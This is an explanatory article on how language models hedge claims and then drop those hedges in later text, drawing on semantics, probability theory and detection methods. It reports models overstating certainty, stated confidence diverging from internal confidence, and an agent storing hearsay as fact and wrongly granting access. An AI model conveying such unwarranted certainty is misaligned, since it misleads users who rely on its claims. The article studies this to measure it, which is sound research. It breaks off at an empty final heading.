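# Hedging words in language model answers: whether stated uncertainty holds in later text, and how to measure it

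## What is a hedge, and what would it mean for one to constrain later text?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often qualify what they write with words such as "likely", "possibly" and "may". Linguists call these words hedges. Having hedged a claim, a model goes on writing, and the sentences that follow may treat the claim as uncertain or as settled. Suppose an engineer asks a model why a web server crashed overnight, and the model answers:

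> A memory leak in the image library possibly caused the crash. The server went down at 4:10 and came back at 4:25. Customers lost no data. Since the leak caused the crash, upgrade the library.

A memory leak is a fault in which a program keeps taking memory without releasing it. In the first sentence, the model presents a leak as one possible cause. Three sentences later, it treats the leak as the cause and recommends a repair on that basis. The two sentences in between have no bearing on why the server crashed. The advice might still be good, but an engineer who reads only the last line has no reason to look for other causes.

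The server answer is fictional, but *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case of the same kind. A radiology report listed a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone. Qwen3 (8B), a small open model, paraphrased the sentence and attributed the space to the disease without a hedge.

### Hedges, boosters and markers of source

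A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers the certainty of a claim. A claim here is a single statement that can be true or false, apart from how certainly it is expressed. *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (Hyland, 2005) traces the term "hedge" to the linguist George Lakoff, who wrote in 1972 of "words whose job it is to make things more or less fuzzy". Hyland gives the example of a scientist who writes "X may cause Y" instead of "X causes Y", which makes the same claim with less commitment. A booster raises the certainty of a claim. *Persuasion, Interaction and the Construction of Knowledge* (Hyland, 2008) lists "definitely", "sure" and "prove" as boosters.

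Each hedge applies to a particular claim, and one answer can express very different levels of certainty about different claims. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) gives the example of a reply that states flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician, then uses "I think" and "I'm not sure" when giving his birth year as 1961. In the server answer, "possibly" applies to the claim that a leak caused the crash. It doesn't apply to the times of the outage, and it leaves open whether the library has a leak at all.

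A later sentence can sound certain without a booster. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people trivia questions about obscure capital cities, along with only the opening words of an AI system's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time after a booster and chose to look it up about 90% of the time after a hedge. They relied on plain statements such as "The answer is..." about as often as on boosted ones. So "the leak caused the crash" probably reads as a confident claim even though it contains no booster.

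People also hedge for reasons other than doubt. Hyland's reasons include protecting the writer's reputation and showing deference to the reader. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) note that speakers hedge more when they address a manager or a teacher. If a model writes "you might want to restart the server" out of politeness, a later "restart the server" loses no information about the evidence. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) tries to separate markers that tie a claim to evidence from "performed hesitancy", which only sounds uncertain. Model-written essays had about twice as much performed hesitancy per sentence as human ones. The comparison is slightly biased against the models, because they were instructed to engage honestly with uncertainty, while the human essays were ordinary magazine and web pieces.

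Markers of source, such as "reportedly" or "according to the night engineer", differ from hedges because they give a claim's origin rather than how likely it is to be true. "The night engineer found that the leak caused the crash" has a source and no hedge. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, shows why the difference matters with an AI agent that hears that "someone said" Alice was promoted, stores her promotion as a fact, and later gives her access she never had. Kwon calls a stored claim uncorrectable when its basis is gone and nobody can check it, and falsely confident when a tentative claim now reads as settled. Dropping a source can make a claim both uncorrectable and falsely confident, while dropping "possibly" only makes it falsely confident.

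Researchers don't always separate hedges from source markers. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025), a study of models labelling data together, uses a list of 70 hedging phrases, given in its appendix, that includes "reportedly" and "supposedly" as well as "likely" and "possibly". The shorter list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) has "seem", "might", "probably" and "unclear", but no markers of reported speech. Counts of "hedges" from two studies may therefore measure different things.

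### Writing one token at a time

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the procedure. Given the text so far, a sequence of tokens w₁ ... wₙ, the model computes a probability for each possible next token:

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ ... wₙ)

The system draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. By the fourth sentence of the server answer, "possibly" is part of the input to every calculation, so it can influence what comes next. But the procedure has no step that records how certain each claim is or blocks a sentence that overstates one.

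Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a model to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The model's answers can be consistent with each other, and at the end it can name an object that fits them all. But if the user regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. No object was fixed at the start, and the answers were consistent because the model conditioned each reply on the earlier ones. In the same way, two runs of the server answer might begin with the same first sentence, but one might end with "since the leak caused the crash" and the other with "if the leak caused the crash".

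Writing one token at a time doesn't rule out planning. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, writing a rhyming couplet, represented the rhyme word "rabbit" internally before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. If something similar happens with advice, a model might already represent "upgrade the library" before it writes "possibly", and the hedge would then have little effect on the ending. That is a guess, since the experiment concerned rhymes.

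### Expressed certainty, intrinsic confidence and accuracy

Three different scores can attach to the claim that the leak caused the crash.

Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds about a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yona and colleagues call it decisiveness and define it as the probability a reader would give the claim from the response alone. That probability varies a good deal between readers. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of about 42%. If we take that average as a rough guide, the first sentence of the server answer scores 0.42.

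Intrinsic confidence is how sure the model is by some measure other than its wording. Yona and colleagues put the same question to the model again, 20 times, and count how many of the new answers contradict the original claim:

intrinsic confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ all new answers)

If 3 of 20 new answers blame something other than the leak, the model's intrinsic confidence is 1 − 3/20, or 0.85. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, apply the same idea to each sentence of a longer response, which suits an answer like this one.

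Accuracy depends on whether the claim is true. If the engineer finds that a full disk brought the server down, the claim is false and scores 0. The wording was more cautious than the model's repeated answers would suggest, and most of those answers were wrong.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model, got 6.3% of the questions right on HLE, a set of hard expert questions. Its reasoning had an average expressed certainty of 0.68, and its average intrinsic confidence was between 0.65 and 0.73, depending on the measure. The low accuracy is weak evidence about today's best models, but the result shows that a model's expressed certainty and its intrinsic confidence can both be much higher than its accuracy. Different measures of intrinsic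 confidence can also give quite different results. For QwQ-32B, on the same questions, an estimate from token probabilities gave 0.61 and one that also used the network's hidden states gave 0.82. It therefore seems unwise to treat any single estimate as the model's "real" confidence.

There is some evidence that models contain information about their reliability that their stated confidence doesn't convey. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) applied a linear predictor to a model's internal activations while the model answered questions. The prompts didn't mention confidence. The predictor's output correlated at 0.80 with how often the model got each question right over repeated attempts.

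Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of claims that turn out true. Among claims held with a confidence of 0.45, about 45 in 100 should be correct. One claim about one server can't establish calibration, because it is either true or false. Faithful calibration is agreement between expressed certainty and intrinsic confidence, whether or not the claim is true. For a single claim, Yona and colleagues score it as

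faithfulness = 1 − |expressed certainty − intrinsic confidence|

The hedged first sentence of the server answer scores 1 − |0.42 − 0.85| = 0.57. The flat restatement scores 0.85 if its expressed certainty is 1. It scores higher because its certainty is closer to the model's intrinsic confidence, but it contradicts the opening's caution without giving the reader a reason for the change. Faithful calibration compares a sentence's expressed certainty with the model's intrinsic confidence, while a dropped hedge is a mismatch between two parts of a text, so a model could improve on one and get worse on the other.

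Fact-checking wouldn't settle the matter either. If the leak did cause the crash, a fact-checker would pass every sentence of the answer. Belem and colleagues treat expressed certainty as separate from both factuality and calibration for similar reasons.

### Three senses of "constrain"

In one sense, a hedge constrains what later text *ought* to say. Bakhshi draws on two philosophers of language to explain this sense. Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers should not claim more than their evidence supports, and Robert Brandom treats an assertion as a commitment that the speaker needs some entitlement to make. Saying that a leak "possibly" caused a crash commits the model to very little. Writing "Since the leak caused the crash" later in the answer uses the stronger claim as a premise, and nothing in the answer entitles the model to it. The overstatement can also mislead readers who base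 further reasoning on it. Logic and probability determine how much certainty is permissible after several uncertain claims are combined, regardless of how any model behaves.

A hedge can also constrain later text in a causal sense, meaning that writing the hedge changes what the model writes afterward. A researcher could test this by giving a model the first sentence of an answer with and without "possibly", having it continue each version many times, and comparing the endings. Reading a single answer can't show whether the hedge had this effect, however cautious the answer is.

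Finally, later text may or may not *match* the hedge. Several methods score this by comparing the certainty of the first statement with that of later ones. Most direct measurements come from models that rewrite text or store it in memory, and there is less evidence on ordinary single answers.

Whether a hedge influences later text is a separate question from whether the later text matches it, and neither answer changes what the model ought to have written. A model that writes cautiously about every crash would produce a matching ending even if "possibly" had no effect on it. A hedge might also change "the leak clearly caused the crash" to "the leak caused the crash", which is weaker but still too strong to match.

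### What counts as a dropped hedge

A hedge is dropped when a text states a claim with a hedge and later states or relies on that claim with more certainty, with nothing in between to justify the change. The server answer fits this definition, but with small changes it would not.

Suppose the model had reported a check before the last sentence: "The log shows memory running out at 4:10, and a snapshot shows the library holding 11 gigabytes it never released." The rise in certainty would then be justified strengthening, because it follows from new evidence. The evidence has to bear on the claim, so the times of the outage wouldn't justify the change, and neither would a bare "on reflection". The model may also have run a check that the reader can't see, and a justified change would then look like a dropped hedge.

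Human writing shows a similar pattern. Hyland found hedges almost three times as often in research articles as in university textbooks from the same disciplines. Textbooks mostly present claims that a field has since accepted, so some of the difference probably reflects evidence that arrived after the articles were published, and some may just reflect textbook style.

A supposition states something flatly, but only inside an assumption, as in "Assume it was the leak. Then an upgrade should prevent another crash." It is a problem if the model later writes "so an upgrade will prevent another crash" without the assumption. "*If* the leak caused the crash, upgrade the library" leaves the cause open, but changing "if" to "since" takes the leak as the cause.

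The model could also recommend the upgrade while still calling the leak a guess: "The leak is only one possibility, but the upgrade takes five minutes and is easy to undo, so try it first." Acting on an uncertain claim is often sensible, especially when the action takes little effort, so the recommendation alone doesn't show that the model has dropped the hedge. "Upgrade the library and watch for another crash" is compatible with doubt about the cause, but "Upgrade the library and close the ticket" treats the leak as the settled cause without mentioning it.

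## What does an earlier "likely" allow a later sentence to say?

A model that says a memory leak "possibly" caused a crash, and later says that it did, hasn't strictly contradicted itself, though an engineer reading the answer might think so. Almost any claim can follow "possibly" without contradicting it. The problem with the server answer is what a writer conveys by choosing that word. "Likely" restricts later sentences more because it implies a rough probability, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive explanations can't total more than 100%.

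### "Might" as a test on information

Veltman, in *Defaults in Update Semantics*, treats the meaning of a sentence as the change it makes to the information of anyone who accepts it. He models a person's information as the set of situations that the person hasn't ruled out. Suppose the engineer has three causes in mind: a leak, a full disk and a power cut. Accepting "a leak caused the crash" removes the disk and the power cut from the set. Accepting "a leak might have caused the crash" removes nothing. The engineer only checks that the leak is still in the set, which is why Veltman describes "might" as a test. If σ is the set of open situations and σ[P] is what remains after someone accepts P, then

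σ[might P] = σ, if σ[P] contains at least one situation

σ[might P] = ∅, if σ[P] contains none

The empty set ∅ marks a breakdown, where P clashes with what the person already takes for granted.

On this account, the order of sentences matters. In Veltman's example, somebody knocks and a speaker says, "Maybe it's John... It's Mary." This is fine because facts often overrule expectations. But if the speaker then adds "Maybe it's John" again, the remark is silly because John has been ruled out. Asher and Pogodalla (2010), in *A Montagovian Treatment of Modal Subordination*, make the same point with "It might be sunny. But it's not sunny", which reads smoothly in that order but not in reverse. So "a leak possibly caused the crash" can come before either "the leak caused the crash" or "the leak had nothing to do with it".

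Yalcin (2007), in *Epistemic Modals*, observes that "It is raining and it might not be raining" sounds contradictory, and that people can't even suppose it, though they can suppose that it is raining and they don't know it. The two halves can't contradict each other in the ordinary way, because then "it might not be raining" would imply that it isn't raining. Yalcin proposes that "might" places a condition on a body of information, not on the weather. No single body of information can both settle that it is raining and leave open that it isn't. If a model writes "the leak caused the crash, though it may have been the disk", its answer is therefore faulty whatever the cause turns out to be.

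The word "may" sometimes reflects other people's information rather than the speaker's. Yalcin notes that "Cheerios may reduce the risk of heart disease" sounds like the result of research, because listeners take it to mean that experts haven't ruled this out. If a model uses "may" in this way and later drops it, the later sentence overstates the experts' position as well as the model's.

None of this rules out the server answer. A set containing only situations with a leak passes the test for "a leak might have caused the crash", so the literal meaning of "possibly" is compatible with certainty. In Veltman's example, the speaker learns something between the two remarks, presumably by opening the door. The model received no new information between its first sentence and its last, but the semantics of "might" doesn't require any.

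### What a plain statement signals

A rule of that kind comes from the study of assertion. In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk (2020) compare three sentences. "Jane left the party, perhaps, but I don't know" is acceptable. "Jane left the party, perhaps; indeed, I know this" is odd, because someone who knows has no reason to hedge. "Jane left the party but I don't know that she did" sounds close to a contradiction, although both halves could be true together. Benton and van Elswyk take these patterns as evidence that people should state something outright only if they know it.

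According to van Elswyk's *Hedging in discourse*, a plain statement signals by default that the speaker knows it is true, and a hedge replaces that signal with a weaker one. If someone says "The monstera wilted", a listener can naturally ask "How do you know?", but the question is out of place after "The monstera wilted, I think".

The model first marked the cause as uncertain with "possibly", then treated it as known when it wrote "since the leak caused the crash". With no evidence in between, one of the two must be wrong. We would usually blame the later one, but the text alone doesn't settle this, because there may have been good grounds for certainty all along, making the hedge unnecessary.

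The change matters to the reader too. Benton and van Elswyk argue that speakers take on less responsibility for a claim when they present themselves as having a weaker grasp of it. In *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk argues that hedging also changes which attitudes a hearer is warranted in forming.

Some philosophers reject a fixed knowledge standard. Benton and van Elswyk discuss Sanford Goldberg, who lets the standard vary with what the people in a conversation need and can reasonably expect, and Rachel McKinnon, who requires only supportive reasons in a suitable context. On McKinnon's view, a speaker might properly either hedge a claim or state it outright on the same evidence, and a later plain statement would then break no rule. Benton and van Elswyk reply that such a view leaves it unclear why anyone would bother to hedge.

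A person can also believe something without being certain of it. *Believing Epistemic Contradictions* gives the example of Ari, a burglar who believes that a house is empty but also believes that someone might still be inside. Ari seems coherent, even though "Ari believes the house is empty and might not be empty" sounds bad. If plain statements can express beliefs like Ari's, going from "almost certainly" to a plain statement may be a small change. Going from "possibly" to "since" is much harder to justify.

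Whether "probably" is a hedge can depend on the question being answered. Benton and van Elswyk give the example "Jane probably left the party." In reply to "Who left the party?", it is a hedged claim about who left. In reply to "Who probably left the party?", it is an unhedged claim about what is probable. Similarly, a model that answers "How likely is it that the leak did this?" with "It's likely" is fully committed to the claim that the leak was likely the cause. Later sentences can treat that claim as settled, but not the stronger claim that the leak was the cause.

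### Sentences that stay inside an earlier "might"

An earlier hedge can cover a later sentence that has no hedge of its own, which linguists call modal subordination. *Modal Subordination* (Roberts, 2015) gives an example in which Hansel and Gretel argue about whether to lock the door of a forest hut, and Gretel warns: "A wolf might come in. It would eat you first!" The "would" limits her second sentence to situations where a wolf comes in, so she isn't predicting that a wolf will eat Hansel. A model can write in the same way: "A leak might have caused the crash. It would have filled the memory within hours, and an upgrade would fix it." The "might" covers both claims in the second sentence, so neither needs a "possibly".

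Changing the verb can mean that a sentence no longer falls under the earlier supposition. Asher and Pogodalla mark "A wolf might enter. It will growl" as unacceptable, because "it" has to refer to an actual wolf and the first sentence introduces only a hypothetical one. In another of Roberts's examples, Hansel fears that there might be a wolf or a bear in the hut. It is odd for him to then say "It got in through the window!", but "It might have gotten in through the window!" is fine. The unacceptable versions sound wrong partly because of the pronoun. When the later sentence names the cause instead, there is often nothing to alert the reader. "A leak might have caused the crash. The leak started on Tuesday" reads easily, even though the second sentence treats a suspected leak as a real one.

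However, a sentence can depend on an earlier supposition without containing "would" or "might". Hansel asks, "What if a wolf gets in?" and Gretel answers, "We're in trouble!" She means that they will be in trouble if a wolf gets in. So an automatic search for sentences without hedges would flag some that are cautious in context.

Roberts's discussion suggests telling the cases apart by asking what would make the sentence wrong. On its own, "The birds will get hungry" is a prediction, and it is wrong if the birds stay well fed. After "If Edna forgets to fill the birdfeeder, she will feel very bad", it is wrong only if Edna forgets and the birds stay well fed anyway. In the server example, if the disk had been the cause and the server crashed again, "the upgrade will prevent another crash" would be mistaken if the model offered it as plain advice, but not if it belonged to a supposition about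 the leak.

A text can also make two suppositions in a row, each with its own consequence. Asher and Pogodalla describe a wolf that might walk in and would growl, followed by a second wolf that might walk in but wouldn't growl. The two don't contradict each other because each "would" depends on its own "might". An answer that considers several causes often has this form: "It might be the leak, in which case memory use would climb all night. It might be the disk, in which case memory use would stay level." Anyone comparing the certainty of different sentences needs to know which supposition each sentence depends on.

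### What "likely" adds

The same information can make both "possibly the leak" and "possibly not the leak" true, but it can't make both "likely the leak" and "likely not the leak" true. Yalcin extends his account to "likely" and "probably" by attaching probabilities to the set of open situations. "Likely P" then holds when the probability of P is above one half. Once a model's answer has called the leak likely, there must be a reason for a later sentence to call it unlikely, state it as fact, or weaken the claim to "possibly". "Possibly" would still be true, but it would suggest more doubt than before.

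A conclusion drawn from uncertain generalisations needs its own hedge. Veltman's logic includes rules such as "adults are normally employed". If we know only that someone is an adult, this rule supports "presumably employed" but not "employed". The hedge is needed because more information can overturn the conclusion. Suppose we learn that the person is also a student, and that students normally aren't employed. The two rules now conflict, and we can't presume either answer. If we then add that students are normally adults, the rule about students is more specific, so the conclusion becomes "presumably not employed". A writer who had dropped "presumably" at the first step would now have to retract a statement of fact.

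For arithmetic we need a more exact figure than "above one half". Surveys have asked people to put numbers on such phrases, but suppose for now that "likely" means 0.7. A model writes: "The leak likely caused the crash. If it did, the upgraded server will likely stay up tonight." Call the leak's having caused the crash A, and the server's staying up tonight B. The probability of B has two parts:

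P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

= 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × P(B given not A)

= 0.49 + 0.3 × P(B given not A)

The answer doesn't state how likely the server is to stay up if something else caused the crash. B's probability could therefore be anywhere from 0.49, if the server is certain to fail again in that case, to 0.79, if it is certain to stay up. So the two sentences don't by themselves justify adding "so the server will likely stay up tonight". For B to reach 0.7, the server would have to be at least as likely to stay up when the leak wasn't the cause as when it was, and then the diagnosis hardly supports the forecast. The probability that A and B are both true is 0.49, and a third "likely" step that depends on both lowers the probability that all three are true to 0.34.

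### How doubt adds up over several premises

Longer arguments obey a general limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) attributes the method to the philosopher Ernest Adams and the original proof to Patrick Suppes, who published it in 1966. The uncertainty of a claim is 1 minus its probability. In a logically valid argument, one whose conclusion must be true if all its premises are, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises:

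U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + U(premise 2) + ... + U(premise n)

The conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false, so the probability that it is false can't exceed the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false.

Suppose a model's answer contains a conclusion that follows from five premises: the log is complete, its clock was right, the memory readings came from this server, nothing else was running, and the vendor's notes are accurate. If each premise is given a probability of 0.9, their uncertainties of 0.1 can add up to 0.5, so the conclusion's probability is only guaranteed to be at least 0.5. If the premises are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the conclusion is at least that probable. Its probability could be higher, because the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false.

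The conclusion's probability can be as low as the guaranteed minimum of 0.5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them, some assignment of probabilities makes the conclusion as uncertain as the limit allows. In the example, this happens when no two premises are false together and any false premise makes the conclusion false. If the five premises are instead all true or all false together, the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.9. So a writer who knows that each premise is "very likely" also needs to know how the possible errors are related to tell how likely the conclusion is.

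The two-step argument about the server fits the same limit if "if A, then B" has the meaning used in the theorem, where it is false only when A is true and B is false. The probability of that here is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Adding the 0.3 uncertainty about the leak gives 0.51, so B has a probability of at least 0.49, as before.

If a conclusion needs ten premises, each with a probability of 0.9, the premises guarantee no minimum probability above zero for the conclusion. Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox is an extreme case. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, "this ticket will lose" has a probability of 0.999 for each ticket. A person who treats each of these statements as certain and then combines them concludes that every ticket will lose, which is false. A long answer that turns each "almost certainly" into a plain statement has the same problem on a smaller scale.

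However, an extra premise doesn't always add doubt. Suppose the case for upgrading requires that the leak is the cause, which has a probability of 0.9, and that the new version fixes it. Two sources support the fix, the vendor's notes and a colleague's test. Each has a 0.8 probability of being right, and either one would be enough. Adding the uncertainties gives 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.5. But the case for the fix fails only if both sources are wrong, and the probability of that is at most 0.2. The total uncertainty is therefore at most 0.1 + 0.2, or 0.3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a refined theorem that gives the same figure by counting each of the interchangeable premises at half weight and ignoring irrelevant premises. Counting the hedges in an argument is therefore a poor way to judge how cautious its conclusion should be.

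### How confidence may change over time

So far the evidence has stayed fixed. A model may also check something partway through an answer, and then its confidence should change. For a coherent reasoner, meaning one whose confidence obeys the laws of probability and who revises it by those laws as evidence arrives, there is still a constraint. The confidence it expects to have later must equal the confidence it has now:

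expected later P(A) = present P(A)

Suppose the model gives the leak 0.7 and is about to read the memory log. If the leak was the cause, the log will show memory running out with probability 0.9. If something else was, it will show this with probability 0.3. The chance of seeing it is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.72. If the log does show memory running out, confidence in the leak should rise to 0.63 ÷ 0.72, or 0.875. If it doesn't, confidence should fall to 0.07 ÷ 0.28, or 0.25. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives

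0.72 × 0.875 + 0.28 × 0.25 = 0.70

If the model's probability after reading the log would average more than 0.7, it should already be above 0.7. The log will probably strengthen the model's case, since that happens 72% of the time, but the less frequent drops must be large enough to keep the average at 0.7.

This rule can't show that any single rise in certainty was unjustified, but it is useful across many claims. Suppose a model first gives each of 100 claims a probability of 0.7, then later asserts or denies each one outright. We would expect it to assert about 70 and deny about 30. If it instead asserts 90 and denies 10, its average confidence has risen from 0.7 to 0.9, counting an assertion as 1 and a denial as 0, and the original confidence does not justify that rise.

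Before blaming dropped hedges, we should consider luck and overly cautious original hedges. Luck is unlikely if the claims are independent, because the number of true claims would have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6, which puts 90 more than four standard deviations above 70. But if all 100 claims depend on the same log file, one good reading could raise them all together, and they would amount to little more than a single test. The original hedges might also have been too cautious. If the model writes "likely" about claims that are true 90% of the time, its later certainty is closer to the truth than its earlier wording. The average still shouldn't have moved in a predictable direction, but the mistake would be in the earlier sentences.

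A harder problem is that writers don't return to every claim. Suppose a model checks 100 claims it had called "likely", restates the 70 it finds true without a hedge, and never mentions the 30 it finds false. Scoring only the restated claims would show average certainty rising from 0.7 to 1, which looks like 70 dropped hedges when there were none. A model that checked nothing and restated the 70 claims that suited its argument would produce the same counts. The whole rise can come from which claims are restated.

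The number of missing claims limits how much selection can explain. If a model restates 40 of the 100 claims with an average certainty of 0.95, the other 60 need to average only 0.53 to keep the overall figure at 0.7, which is plausible. If it restates 90 at 0.95, the overall average is at least 0.855, even if its certainty in the other 10 has fallen to zero. If the claims are independent, that rise is too large to attribute to chance. Cases in between require measuring the certainty the model now assigns to the claims it stopped mentioning.

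### How well models combine words like "likely"

To follow these rules, a model must be able to work out what several hedged statements jointly support. Sileo and Moens (2022), in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, built an early test of this. They took simple, unrelated facts such as "John went to the kitchen", gave each a phrase like "it is likely that", and joined facts with "and", "or" or "exactly one of". A program for probabilistic logic then calculated how likely a further combination was. The model had to choose between a phrase that fitted the result and one off by at least 40 percentage points. In the harder version, the premises were themselves combinations of earlier statements.

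Two language researchers scored 97.0% on a sample of the easier version and 93.5% on a sample of the harder one. GPT-2, a small text generator from 2019, scored 50%, the same as guessing. RoBERTa, a small model that fills in missing words, scored about 63% on both. After training on the easier version, RoBERTa reached 97.8% on it but only 81.6% on the harder one, so some of what it learned didn't carry over to longer combinations. When Sileo and Moens trained it on the harder version, it reached 91.1%. They made the facts independent by design, so the test leaves out the difficulty of errors that occur together.

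*QUITE* (Schrader, Lange and colleagues, 2024) set a more realistic task with larger models. It used ordinary sentences to describe published networks of causes and effects from areas such as medicine, car insurance and severe weather. One version used percentages and the other used phrases such as "there is almost no chance that". The model was given some observations and had to state the probability of another event as a number. Networks in the test set took an average of about 27 premises to describe.

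GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to reason step by step about causes, gave the exact answer to 37.1% of questions when the premises used numbers and 8.7% when they used words. This gap exaggerates the effect of the wording, because "unlikely" doesn't determine an exact number. Root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of the errors, is a fairer comparison. It was 0.326 with numbers and 0.341 with words, while always answering 50% gave 0.363. GPT-4 Turbo therefore did only slightly better than a fixed guess in both versions, and most of its difficulty seems to have been with the calculation. A smaller model, trained to translate the text into a formal program for a separate solver, had an error of 0.244 with numbers. With words, its error was 0.319, and about two-thirds of its translations didn't produce a valid answer.

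These scores are out of date, since GPT-4 Turbo is more than two years old and current models are far better at mathematics. Both tests also use hedges that someone else wrote, so a model could pass them and still overstate its own conclusions. But the pattern of errors in QUITE is relevant to the crashed server. The language models did best when they reasoned from a cause to its effects. They mostly failed when they had to reason from an effect back to its cause, or to lower their confidence in one cause when told of another. To answer an engineer's question about a crash, a model has to do both. It has to infer a leak from the failure, then lower its confidence in the leak if the disk turns out to have been full.

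## How can a dropped hedge be detected and counted?

An engineer can find the dropped hedge in the server answer by reading it. To find dropped hedges in thousands of answers, a program has to spot each hedge, judge how certain the statements sound, work out which statements make the same claim, and check whether any evidence appears between them. Researchers have tested programs that spot hedges and programs that compare two sentences. They have done much less work on linking claims within an answer, and apparently none on checking the evidence between them.

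### Finding hedges

The simplest detector is a list of words such as "may", "possibly" and "reportedly". Kwon built FACTWASH, a tool that checks stored memories against the conversations they came from, around lists like this. Kwon tested the lists on sentences from biomedical papers, encyclopedia articles and news in which other researchers had already marked hedges, negations or attributions. Kwon used half of the documents to add missing terms, under a rule fixed in advance, and measured recall, the share of marked cases that a detector finds, on the other half. Recall for negation rose from 0.88 to 0.94, and then no further terms met the rule. Recall rose from 0.47 to 0.66 for hedges and from 0.42 to 0.49 for attribution. Kwon describes both as stalling near half, which fits the 0.49 for attribution better than the 0.66 for hedges.

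English has only a few explicit ways to say "not", but there is no fixed set of ways to express uncertainty. Kwon wrote a set of unusual hedges and added forty terms to the word lists to catch them, which raised recall on that set from 25% to 92%. On a second set, written afterwards, recall was 14%, and three more rounds of additions raised it only to 29%. The lists missed expressions such as "my sense is" and "scuttlebutt".

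A language model can find hedges that a word list misses because it isn't limited to a fixed vocabulary. Kwon gave Claude Haiku 4.5 one sentence at a time and asked whether the sentence was hedged or attributed, and which words showed this. The program discarded any reply that quoted words not in the sentence. On 200 sentences, recall for hedges was 0.79, compared with 0.62 for the word list. On another 200, recall for attribution was 0.60, compared with 0.45. Precision, the share of reported cases that were real, barely changed. Liu and Cohan also use a model to extract hedges, and their prompt covers phrases such as "I can't respond with certainty", which few word lists would contain.

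Missed hedges cause more trouble when we compare two statements. If the detector misses the first hedge, it leaves the claim out of the count. If it finds the first hedge but misses the second, it reports a dropped hedge where there was none. Suppose a model hedges a claim twice, in different words, and the detector's misses are independent. With a recall of 0.62, the chance of a false report is 0.62 × 0.38, or 24%. Raising recall to 0.79 only reduces this to 0.79 × 0.21, or 17%. In a small pilot reported in *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026), a model reworded "(unconfirmed)" as "pending confirmation", and the word counter wrongly recorded the hedge as lost.

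### Putting numbers on hedges

Detecting a hedge and measuring its strength are separate tasks. Since the 1960s, psychologists have asked people to put numbers on phrases such as "likely". Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined several of these surveys into a table of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. The values range from 0 for "impossible" to 0.99 for "definite", with "tossup" at 0.50.

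*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared 19 language models with a review of 20 human studies by the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz. People put "possible" at about 37% on average, but their answers clustered near zero and near 50%, so the average describes few of them. The models averaged about 51%. The first sentence of the server answer could therefore reasonably be scored at either of these averages, or at the 42% from the surveys that Ulmer and colleagues cite.

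In the human data that Petridis and colleagues use, the average probabilities for the opposites "likely" and "unlikely" total 85%, not 100%. If "likely" means 70%, "unlikely" means 15%. A model that first writes "it's likely that the disk was fine" and later "it's unlikely that the disk failed" would appear to raise its certainty that the disk was fine from 70% to 85%. Some readers may take the second version as stronger, but the model has probably just changed its phrasing.

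One response to this spread is to give each hedge a probability distribution over how confident it sounds, as in the lexicon used by *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026). A researcher could use such distributions to estimate how often a reader would find the later of two statements more certain. However, the lexicon's distributions come from a group of language models rather than from people.

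A table of phrases also has no entry for a statement without a hedge. Duan and colleagues score a response by averaging the values of all its hedges, because people tend to average when one statement has several. The only hedge in the server answer is "possibly", so the whole answer gets the score for that word. The clause "Since the leak caused the crash" contains no hedge, so it doesn't affect the score, although it is the statement that matters most.

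A trained model can score the confidence of whole sentences, with or without hedges. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had four models write answers at five levels of confidence and paid people to rate the confidence of 10,000 of them from 0 to 100. A small model trained on some of these ratings had a typical error of about 7 points on other answers. GPT-5's typical error was about 14 points with a simple prompt and about 17 with the scoring prompt from Yona and colleagues. The small model scored a benchmark in just over a second, while GPT-5 took more than ten minutes.

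The small model's advantage is probably smaller in practice. For each level of confidence, Tao and colleagues discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from the average given by a group of careful workers. Only 12,762 of 50,000 ratings survived, and the final test used the 1,622 answers that still had at least three ratings. This filter removed careless ratings, but it must also have removed honest disagreement about what the phrases mean. The small model was trained on ratings filtered in the same way, while GPT-5 was not.

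### Comparing two statements directly

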